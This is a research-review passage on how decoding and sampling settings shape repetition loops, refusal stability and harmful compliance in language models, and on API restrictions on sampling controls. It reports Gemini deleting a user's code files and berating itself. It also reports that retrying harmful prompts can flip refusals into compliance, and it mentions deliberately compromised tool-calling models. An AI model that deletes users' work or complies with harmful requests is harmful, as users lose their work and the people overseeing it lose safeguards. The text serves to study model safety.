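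To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a maze in which one of five paths from a junction led to the goal, using training examples that often returned to the start. At temperature 1 the severe looping largely disappeared, but the model's routes still averaged 67 steps, against 25 for a perfect learner, and only 72 per cent reached the goal within the allowed length. The real models behaved similarly. OpenThinker3 mostly stopped looping at high temperatures, but its responses remained much longer than its teacher's.

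In other cases temperature works well. In a second maze, the training examples chose evenly at random among five paths. The trained model learned nearly even probabilities, but the small differences between them persisted from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding therefore repeatedly chose the same wrong paths and reached the goal only 44 per cent of the time. Sampling raised this to about 99 per cent, with routes no longer than necessary. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a reasonable fix when learning errors are small and a stopgap when they are large.

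The maze experiments also suggest that self-reinforcement might come from a small amount of repetitive training data. When 1 in 1,000 training examples was an endless loop, the model behaved almost normally at the start of a route, but once it had gone round a loop several times, the probability of going round again climbed towards 1. A few repetitive pages in a huge training set might have the same effect on a real model, although nobody has traced a particular loop back to such pages.

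### Decoder, weights or the pair

Holtzman and colleagues changed the decoder and kept the weights fixed, while the comparison between OpenThinker3 and QwQ did the reverse. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, varied both. They took a Llama model and pruned it, which means removing parts of the network to make it cheaper to run, then gave it some further training to restore its abilities. They measured how often the original and pruned versions fell into repetition when continuing Wikipedia text:

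| Weights | Sampling with top-p 0.9 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned by width | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Pruned by depth | 15.4% | 63.7% |

Switching to greedy decoding increases looping by about 21 points in the original model and about 51 in the width-pruned one. The decoder's effect depends on the model's weights, so no fixed share of looping can be attributed to the decoder.

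Lee and colleagues also found that a small change could prevent many loops. They returned to where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and let it continue. In the original model, this reduced the looping rate from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent under sampling. As with the forking tokens in the branching experiments, whether a loop starts can depend on a choice between tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

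The prompt matters as well. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some ask for long division to hundreds of decimal places, and others are puzzles with many repeated steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. They count both runs of repeating digits and repeated sentences. These are some of their results for open reasoning models:

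| Model | AIME 2025, temperature 0.1 | LoopBench, 0.1 | LoopBench, 0.6 | LoopBench, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10% | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | 0% | 46% | 30% | 20% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10% | 53% | 41% | 48% |

Higher temperatures reduced looping in most of these models but hardly affected Phi-4-reasoning. Top-k and top-p also changed a little between the settings, and a mild repetition penalty was on throughout. At a temperature of 0.1, QwQ-32B had no loops on AIME but a looping rate of 46 per cent on LoopBench, so a tester who had used only AIME would have concluded that it almost never looped.

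Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Pipis and colleagues compared models within families, and LoopBench rates also fall as size increases in the R1-Distill-Qwen family. They don't fall in the Qwen3 family, where the 8B, 14B and 32B models all looped in 35 to 41 per cent of cases at temperature 0.1. Size predicts looping poorly across families. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped much less than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model four times as large, so what a model learned seems to matter more than its size.

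In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) compared model families at fixed settings on a far larger scale. They gave sixteen open models short openers such as "Actually," with no chat formatting, and collected 16,000 outputs from each at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They counted an output as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5 per cent of the text. The rate was 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek models and 10.3 per cent for Qwen models. More than 96 per cent of these loops continued to the length limit. The missing chat formatting probably made loops more common than they are in a chatbot, so the difference between families is more informative than either rate.

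The models also repeated different words. Formatting marks, such as the start of a block of code, dominated the loops of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Polite phrases like "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 28 per cent of Qwen's loops, often with emojis, but in under 1 per cent of DeepSeek's. Llama's loops included web addresses of social media accounts, and at least one output linked to real personal pages. All these models had the same openers and settings, so the differences in wording must come from what each model had learned.

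Looping therefore depends on the weights, the decoder and the prompt together. The weights determine how likely a repeat is and how fast that likelihood grows, while the decoder determines how often the model produces the repeat and whether it can escape the loop. "OpenThinker3-1.5B is a loopy model" is an incomplete claim about a disposition because it leaves out the decoding setting and the prompts. A complete claim is that OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30 per cent of its greedy responses to AIME problems.

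### Gemini's self-loathing loops

According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* (2025), users of Google's Gemini posted replies between June and early August 2025 in which the chatbot berated itself while working on tasks, with statements such as "I am a failure" and "I quit". PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025) reports on the best-known case, in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a coding bug. It then called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe and "all possible and impossible universes", before writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

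On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, Google's product lead for AI Studio, replied to a post about the problem. Kilpatrick called it "an annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix, and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day".

Looping explains the 86 copies very well. Once the context contains a few copies of a short sentence, another copy becomes the most likely continuation, and truncation may then remove every alternative. The count of 86 therefore shows little except that a loop started and nothing stopped it.

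Self-reinforcement probably also explains some of the text before the exact repeats. "I am a disgrace to my profession" and "I am a disgrace to my family" differ only in the last word, and each use of the shared wording makes the next more likely. Duan and colleagues saw a similar progression in reasoning models, which tended to make the same point in different words before they began looping on identical sentences. Many of these earlier sentences expressed doubt or frustration, such as "I'm stuck." The researchers could often detect this phase from the models' internal states more than 1,000 tokens before the exact repetition began, though their detector also wrongly flagged 24 to 34 per cent of normal responses.

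Repetition can't explain Gemini's first "I am a disgrace", because there was nothing yet to repeat. The conversation and the weights must have made that sentence likely enough for the decoder to pick it. The conversation contained a series of failed attempts to fix a bug, which could have led to a plain apology or another attempt but in this case led to self-abuse. Gemini may have learned this from people venting about code in its training data, or later training may have encouraged excessive apology. Google has not published evidence for either. Kwon and Zou's comparison of model families shows that a stuck model can just as easily repeat "let me know" or a formatting mark, so the misery in Gemini's loops needs a separate explanation.

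Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) describes an earlier case, a screenshot from June in which Gemini called itself a fool and wrote that, after so many errors, "I can no longer be trusted." It then deleted the code files it had created. The two statements don't repeat each other, and repetition doesn't explain why the model deleted the files.

Google's explanation therefore addresses why the text repeated, but not why the repeated words were self-loathing. A stronger repetition penalty could have removed the 86 copies while leaving the first insult and the file deletion as likely as before. The explanation is also incomplete on repetition, because "bug" could refer to a decoding setting, a missing penalty, a fault in the serving software or a flaw in the weights. Kilpatrick's post didn't specify which, and PC Gamer noted that he had not followed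 up by the time it published.

To judge whether Gemini had a disposition towards self-abuse, we would need to know how often it wrote a *first* self-loathing sentence after failing at a task, and how often other models did so in the same position. Several users reported this behaviour over about two months, so a single freak sample is unlikely to explain it. But we can't calculate a rate from their reports, because nobody outside Google knows how many failed coding sessions ended with an ordinary apology.

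## How far sampling settings move refusals and harmful answers

Gibberish and endless loops are easy to recognise as possible side effects of sampling. A fluent reply, such as help with a request the chatbot should have refused, is harder to judge. Sampling settings might raise the average rate of harmful answers across many prompts, or they might leave that average unchanged and make the answers to any one prompt vary more between tries. Either effect can produce an alarming screenshot, but only the first makes the model more harmful overall.

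### Average rate and consistency

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured both effects for a different kind of change, rounding a model's weights to 4 bits so that it fits on a phone or laptop. Kaya gave the original model and the rounded copy the same n harmful prompts, then counted the prompts on which only the original complied (b) and those on which only the copy did (c):

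shift = (c − b) / n

churn = (b + c) / n

The shift is the change in the average rate, and churn is the share of prompts whose label changed. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get past refusals, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied on 54 where the copy did not, and the reverse was true on 13. Churn was about 17 per cent, and compliance fell by 10.3 percentage points. In another test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to 562 harmful requests and had each version continue. Fifty-two prompts changed in each direction, so churn was 18.5 per cent and the shift was zero. Anyone comparing the two versions on a handful of prompts would have seen a similar number of changed answers in both tests, although the average rate moved only in the first.

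Sampling alone can cause this much churn. Kaya ran the original weights twice at temperature 0.7, again supplying the start of the reply, and the outcome differed between the two runs on 15 per cent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. The differences between an original run and a 4-bit run were hardly more frequent, at 18 and 19 per cent respectively.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that quantization flipped up to 21 per cent of responses between biased and unbiased, even when the overall bias score stayed the same. Responses with high uncertainty were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones.

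### Twenty tries at 876 harmful requests

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested the effect of temperature. Four open models each responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Larsen used no system prompt and switched truncation off. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

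Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) for a prompt is the share of replies that received the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

where N is the number of replies. One request for a copyrighted passage received 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, for an index of 10/20, or 0.5. An index of 1 means that every reply got the same label. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

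The flip rate is simpler. It is the share of prompts that received more than one label. These are the rates over the five seeds at each temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8 per cent at temperature 0 to 19.4 per cent at 1.0. The mean SSI fell much less, from 0.977 to 0.942, because a prompt counts as flipped if even one of its five replies differs.

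Larsen also reports a Kendall's W of 0.038, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that the four temperatures had the same order of stability for every prompt. The effect of temperature is too consistent to be chance, but it is small, because 72 to 82 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, got the same label in all 20 tries across the four temperatures.

The average rate of full compliance did not rise with the flips. It was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0 per cent. Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help with the request, in which case the models had not become safer. This is plausible, since La Rosa found that the same Llama model, also without truncation, scored 30 points lower on a set of school maths problems at temperature 1.3 than at 0.7. But Larsen did not score coherence, so the explanation is untested.

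A model's refusal rate is also a poor guide to its consistency. Gemma was the most stable of the four models but refused least often, in 78.5 per cent of replies. Qwen 3 refused in 92.5 per cent, yet its responses flipped at least once in 20 tries on 27.7 per cent of prompts, the highest share of any model. All four models were tested with the same prompts and settings, so the 14-point gap in refusals comes from the models themselves.

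The word "flip" can also make the results sound worse than they are. Across all 20 tries, an average of 24.9 per cent of prompts flipped, but this falls to 11.4 per cent if partial compliance counts as refusal. More than half of the flipping prompts never produced full compliance and only varied between a refusal and a hedged answer. Larsen also sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89 per cent of the 112 about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Most people who hear that a model's safety is unstable don't picture a model that sometimes recites song lyrics and sometimes declines.

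Larsen tested 876 prompts on four models, and 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs produced at least one full compliance. The median pair among those 454 had an expected two queries to a full compliance. Someone who posts a screenshot of a harmful answer after three refusals may therefore have found a prompt that the model complies with about half the time, and a reader who tries the same prompt once and gets a refusal hasn't shown that the screenshot is fake.

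### Flips that come from the judge

Some flips happen because the judge labels identical replies differently. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can produce different text on repeated runs, probably because of small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations. But for some prompts, all five of a model's replies at this setting were identical, so any difference in their labels must have come from the judge.

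Larsen found that the judge gave mixed labels to identical replies on 9 of 154 prompts with Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama. Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at temperature 0, so the judge alone caused at least 11 per cent of them. The share could be much higher. If the judge had been equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would have produced about 51 flips by itself, although prompts with identical replies may not be typical. Larsen could not run this check for Qwen 3 or Gemma.

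The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which likely made its verdicts less consistent. Lowering the temperature should help, but Tamba (2026) argues in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that controlling it does not by itself make safety verdicts reproducible.

Larsen also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, on the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1 per cent of labels. When Larsen kept only the replies on which they agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent. Larsen cautions against attributing the whole difference to the judges. Judges tend to disagree on borderline replies, so removing those replies also removes some real variation in the model's behaviour. The filter also keeps any mistakes that both judges made.

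Average rates also depend on the judge. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and estimated that 38 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies were harmful when the start of the reply was supplied, while the judge model's figure was 21 per cent. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, but the judge tended to label a reply harmful only if the harmful content appeared. Two studies that differ only in this choice could report very different rates for the same model at the same temperature.

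### Why the average can stay still while answers flip

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families, each at three numerical precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses. Their measure of decision instability, DFR, reached 53.0 per cent at temperature 1.0 among the models most vulnerable to harmful requests. Yet the average rate at which harmful requests succeeded could change only modestly.

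Raising the temperature can make a model's answers to individual prompts less consistent without changing average attack success. In an invented example, a model always refuses 47 of 100 harmful prompts and could either refuse or comply with the other 53. Greedy decoding gives each of those 53 prompts one fixed answer, and the model might comply with 20 and refuse 33. At temperature 1.0, suppose it instead complies with each of the 53 about 38 per cent of the time. A full pass through the prompts still produces about 20 harmful answers, so average attack success stays at about 20 per cent. But with enough repeats, nearly all 53 prompts will receive both kinds of answer, and the share of prompts that flip will rise from zero to about 53 per cent.

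The number of repeats has a large effect on such figures. If a model complies with a prompt with probability p and otherwise refuses, the chance of seeing both answers in n independent tries is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a flip on each try is 0.1, the chance of at least one flip is 41 per cent with five tries and 88 per cent with twenty. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of samples, and Prasad and Pal's 53 per cent isn't directly comparable with Larsen's 23.6 per cent for Llama.

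Reducing the weights' precision to 4 bits left attack success unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent. Combining 4-bit weights with high temperature usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Prasad and Pal conclude that sampling is the larger risk, and that safety claims at higher temperatures should include stability as well as average attack success.

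Temperature changes the average harmfulness of answers in some models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in fine-tuned models. The higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness score of models based on Llama but had no discernible effect on those based on Mistral. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found that changing the generation settings alone could greatly increase the rate of harmful answers from older open models. The direction and size of the change in average harmfulness therefore depend on the model, and probably on its safety training, whereas higher temperatures made answers less consistent in all four of Larsen's models.

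### Refusals at temperatures up to 2.0

Larsen and Prasad and Pal stopped at temperature 1.0. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) went up to 2.0 with seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They gave the models 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse, and identified the ones each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten replies to each of those prompts at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and counted how many were still refusals.

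Howard and colleagues had to avoid mistaking gibberish for compliance. With Llama-3.1-8B's default truncation (top-p 0.9), a detector flagged 70.5 per cent of the model's replies as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97 per cent at 2.0. The researchers therefore used a tighter truncation rule for Llama and kept the other models' defaults. They also counted a lost refusal as a coherent non-refusal only if the reply passed the detector.

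At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9 per cent of sampled replies were still coherent refusals. The chance of getting at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries was higher:

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
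| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

The lost refusals seem to cluster on certain prompts. If every refused prompt had the same 8.1 per cent chance of losing its refusal on each try, about 57 per cent of them would lose it at least once in ten tries, but the highest figure in the table is 38.2 per cent. Part of the gap arises because garbled replies count as lost refusals but not as coherent non-refusals. The rest is presumably because some refusals are firm enough to survive even at temperature 2.0, while sampling often reverses weaker ones.

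This test starts from prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so it can only find lost refusals and misses any that sampling might add. A broader measure for Llama-3.1-8B moved much less. On the largest set of prompts, the share that the model correctly refused or correctly answered was 83.8 per cent at temperature 1.0 and 82.4 per cent at 2.0, with garbled replies counted as errors. Changes in wrongful refusals and harmful answers can cancel out in that total, so it doesn't prove that harmful answers stayed equally common.

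Howard and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5-7B's refusals break down under sampling. Of its 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2.0, 43 per cent of samples diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, while the rest refused in other words. The samples branched early, as described for hostile text, but many of the branches still led to a refusal.

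The weights largely determined whether a model would refuse or answer before sampling began. Given one prompt that a model would refuse under greedy decoding and one that it would answer, a simple classifier using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt ranked the refused prompt higher more than 99 per cent of the time, in all seven models. Temperature determined how often the sampled text departed from the greedy outcome.

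A change to the decoder can undo most of these departures. The method the paper is named after first decodes greedily and checks whether the reply opens like a refusal. If it does, the user gets that reply. Otherwise the software discards it and samples a new one at the high temperature as usual. This raised the share of refusals preserved at temperature 2.0 from 91.9 to 98.3 per cent without changing the weights. It can't help with harmful prompts that the model answers even under greedy decoding.

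### Filtering gibberish out of misalignment scores

Incoherent text also complicates research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues drew wide attention to the effect in 2025. Garbled text can score low for alignment with human values simply because it is useless, so counting every low score as misalignment would exaggerate the problem.

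The usual solution is to score each answer twice, from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. *Position* (2026) describes the method. The researchers gave each trained model eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, collected 150 answers to each, and had GPT-4o mini score them. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment:

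misalignment rate = (coherent answers with alignment below 30) / (all coherent answers)

After training on a dataset of aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) were misaligned. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same thresholds to exclude gibberish and refusals that might score low on alignment.

The filter is meant to keep harmful answers that make sense. Under the judge instructions in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a completely wrong answer, such as something a mean person might say, can still score 100 for coherence. Gemini's "please die" message would presumably pass, while most of Llama's output at temperature 2.0 with its default truncation would not.

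Researchers differ in how strictly they filter answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) normally drops answers with a coherence score of 50 or less, but in some experiments it raises the threshold to 99 to keep only clearly coherent answers. In some experiments it also removes answers that are mostly code or recipes, because these can reflect the subject of the training data rather than a harmful tendency.

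*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reduces noise from the judge. It averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of sampling a single score. If a judge gives equal probability to 20 and 40, a sampled score would make the answer count as misaligned half the time, whereas the average is 30 on every run. A similar method might have avoided some of the inconsistent labels in Larsen's experiment.

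A coherence filter makes misalignment rates harder to compare across temperatures, because the number of coherent answers also changes. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are coherent at temperature 1.0, and 45 of those are misaligned, a rate of 5 per cent. If only 500 are coherent at a higher temperature, and 30 of those are misaligned, the reported rate rises to 6 per cent, although users would see a third fewer coherent misaligned answers. A fair comparison includes both the share of answers that failed the filter and the misalignment rate among those that passed.

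Passing the filter also doesn't show that a behaviour is common at ordinary settings, because a reply that includes unlikely tokens sampled at high temperature can still score well for coherence. Researchers still need to repeat the test at another temperature to find out how much temperature contributed.

### From harmful requests to unprompted misconduct

These experiments mostused open models with between 3 and 27 billion parameters, which are much smaller than leading commercial models are thought to be. Larsen notes that larger and closed models may be more or less stable. There is no obvious trend with size even among the models Howard and colleagues tested, since the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more refusals at temperature 2.0 than two smaller Qwen models.

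The prompts in these experiments are a bigger problem for explaining viral screenshots. Nearly all were harmful requests, used to measure whether the model refused. In the best-known public cases, the user wanted help with homework or a coding bug, and the model became abusive without being asked. Models get extensive training in refusing dangerous requests, and temperature can disrupt the first few words of a refusal. An insult during homework help involves no refusal, so a flip rate for harmful requests can't be used to estimate how often such insults appear.

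Howard and colleagues took prompts that each model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at temperature 2.0. Between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent of the samples were harmful, depending on the model. Temperature may not have caused all of these. The starting answers were all labelled harmless, so judging errors and ordinary variation could only push the rate up. Isolating the effect of the higher setting would require a comparison at temperature 1.0. The prompts also came from safety tests, which cover dangerous subjects much more often than ordinary conversations do.

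Evidence about models that can take actions is limited. In *SilentCall* (2026), models with ordinary fine-tuning never made the malicious tool call under study at any temperature from 0 to 2.0, although only the deliberately compromised models had been trained to make it.

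## Which settings users of developer consoles can still change

Most of these temperature experiments used open models, because anyone running an open model can choose its settings. People who use a leading commercial model through a console or an API have much less control. As of December 2026, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, do not let users change temperature or top-p on their newest models. Under OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove both settings from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which some models don't offer. Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

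These rules apply on the companies' own APIs:

| Company | Models | From | A user's temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 reasoning models | August 2025 | Generally rejected |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Accepted at effort "none" |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | April 2026 | Error unless they match the defaults |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Ignored |
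| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | No effect |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | 2026 | Accepted at effort "none" |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | Not supported |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6, K2.7 Code and K3 | 2026 | Error unless they match the fixed values |
| Any | Open-weight models that users run themselves | Always | Adjustable |

The restrictions at Anthropic and Google also cover top-k. Google's restrictions apply to every Gemini release after 3.6 Flash, and future generations will return an error instead of ignoring the restricted fields. According to Google's list of API changes, Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October 2026, so a user's temperature setting can't affect it, whether the API ignores the value or rejects it.

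The rules for GPT-5 models are harder to establish. OpenAI's developer reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists temperatures from 0 to 2, with a warning that support differs between models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error stating that the model supports only the default of 1. Another user could find no clear official list of supported settings, and a reply in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* supplied an unofficial one. According to that list, reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning effort is set to "none".

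Companies that host the same weights can also set different rules. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature of Kimi K3 and sets its top-p to 0.95, but NVIDIA's *Request response from the model* lists temperatures from 0 to 1 for NVIDIA's hosted copy and recommends 1.0. A report of "Kimi K3 at temperature 0.2" could therefore be accurate for NVIDIA's copy but not for Moonshot AI's.

### Reasons and objections

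The companies have given few reasons for the change. Anthropic recommends using prompts to guide a model's behaviour, and points out that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Google suggests that developers who want more consistent answers write explicit rules into the system prompt. Neither explains why it had to remove the settings rather than advise against using them. Part of the reason may be that reasoning models loop more at low temperatures.

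A post in *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a thread on Google's developer forum, argues against the changes. It says that scientists need exact settings to reproduce a study, that safety researchers need to test a model across a range of temperatures, and that customer service, coding and fiction each call for a different amount of randomness. A reply says that a Google developer suggested writing better prompts, and calls this absurd.

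The critics are right that prompts and temperature have different effects. A prompt can make one answer much more likely than the others, but the software still draws at random from the resulting probabilities. Their demand for perfectly reproducible output is weaker, because even greedy decoding did not produce it in Larsen's repeated runs at temperature zero.

The objection about safety research matters most for attribution. Outsiders can't repeat Larsen's temperature comparison on Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI also tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on, so developers can't check how unlikely a strange word was.

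The thread also contains mistakes about which models let users change sampling settings. The original post calls Gemini the only major API without sampling control and credits Claude Opus 4.8 with full control, although Anthropic had already removed it starting with Opus 4.7. The reply claims that all Chinese models let users set temperature and top-p, which is untrue of Kimi K3 on Moonshot's API. Anyone investigating a screenshot should look up which settings the exact model allowed on that date.

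### What fixed sampling rules out

A user's temperature setting can't explain strange output from a model with fixed sampling, such as GPT-6 Astra. It could explain gibberish from GPT-5.2 at effort "none" or from an open-weight model run at home, where the user could have set the temperature to 2.

Even when users can't change the sampling settings, a default temperature of 1, as on GPT-5 nano, leaves room for unlikely tokens. The restriction rules out the possibility that the user got a strange reply by changing those settings to sample from an unusual distribution. The reply then has to come from some mix of chance, the context, the weights and the serving stack, including whatever sampling settings the company chose.

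Claude Opus 4.7 and later models and Gemini 3.6 Flash also reject requests in which the developer has written the start of the model's reply, a technique Kaya used with small open models. Users of these newer commercial models would have to get the same opening through the prompt.

### Entered and effective settings

Many people reach Claude through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. If a user sets the temperature to 0.2, the request succeeds, but the effective settings, meaning those actually applied, are the defaults. The same request to Anthropic's own API would produce an error. Low temperatures favour likely tokens, but an OpenRouter screenshot of a hostile Opus 4.7 reply next to a temperature of 0.2 is no evidence that the reply was close to the model's most likely answer.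 A high displayed temperature would likewise be a poor reason to dismiss the reply.

OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Sonnet 5. Cloudflare, another intermediary, publishes an example request that sets a temperature of 0.8 for Opus 4.7. Because Anthropic's API would reject that value, the example can work only if something removes it before the request reaches Anthropic.

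A developer's program can also drop a setting before sending it. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a programming library, warns that a temperature left in its old place in the code does nothing. Its corrected example sets a temperature of 0.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which doesn't support that setting.

Software sometimes adds settings that the user never chose. When requests for Opus 4.7 failed in the code editor Cursor, a reply in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* acknowledged that Cursor was still sending a temperature automatically. The error revealed this hidden value, which an older model would have applied without the user noticing. OpenRouter's *Parameters* says the service fills in its own defaults, such as a temperature of 1.0, if certain settings are missing.

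A company's console can lock a setting that its API still lets developers change. In *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, Manuel_Cojulun found that Google had done this with the model's temperature. A reply confirmed that Google locked it intentionally, because it recommends the default temperature for Gemini 3 models.

A setting can also stop working without any change to the user's code. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A program that had set a temperature of 0.2 on the older model would have kept running, but the newer model ignores the value.

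Reasoning effort has had the same problem. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its main effort field for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a second field called "verbosity" worked. Anyone who used the main field to compare "low" with "high" on these models before that date ran the same setting twice.

API responses sometimes include the value actually used for a setting. OpenAI's API returns the service tier (the class of processing) it used, which may differ from the one the developer requested. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the response also shows how much of its earlier reasoning the model could reuse. A saved response with these fields is better evidence than a screenshot of the console.

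### Defaults that change

A setting can change over time even when users leave it at its default. In 2025 Anthropic changed its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference for Amazon's Bedrock service, still lists 0.999 as Claude's default.

The new default excludes some tokens that the old one allowed. Together, these tokens have a probability of at most about 1 per cent at each step, but small chances add up over a long reply, so the same code could produce a word one month that it could not produce the next.

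Switching models can change the default temperature substantially. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists defaults of 0.0 for the older moonshot-v1 models, 0.6 for the Kimi K2 series and 1.0 for the K2 thinking models. A developer who left the temperature field blank and updated only the model's name could go from greedy decoding to ordinary sampling. Any change in behaviour could then come from the new weights or the new temperature.

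OpenAI's defaults even affect whether a request works. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer complains that the default reasoning effort keeps changing within the GPT-5 family. GPT-5.4 accepts a request that includes a temperature but no effort level, while GPT-5.5 rejects it.

### Reasoning effort and the system prompt

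Reasoning effort is now the main numerical or graded control on many of these models. Claude Opus 5 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Kimi K3 has three. Google calls its version a thinking level. These are some of the defaults on the companies' APIs:

| Model | Default |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium |
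| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal |
| Kimi K3 | Max |

Temperature rescales token scores that the weights have already produced, whereas effort can change the scores themselves, because a model that thinks for longer has more of its own text in the context when it begins the answer. Effort can therefore lead the model to a different answer or to different actions, but it can't explain a strange reply the way a high temperature can, by letting in tokens that the model scored as very unlikely.

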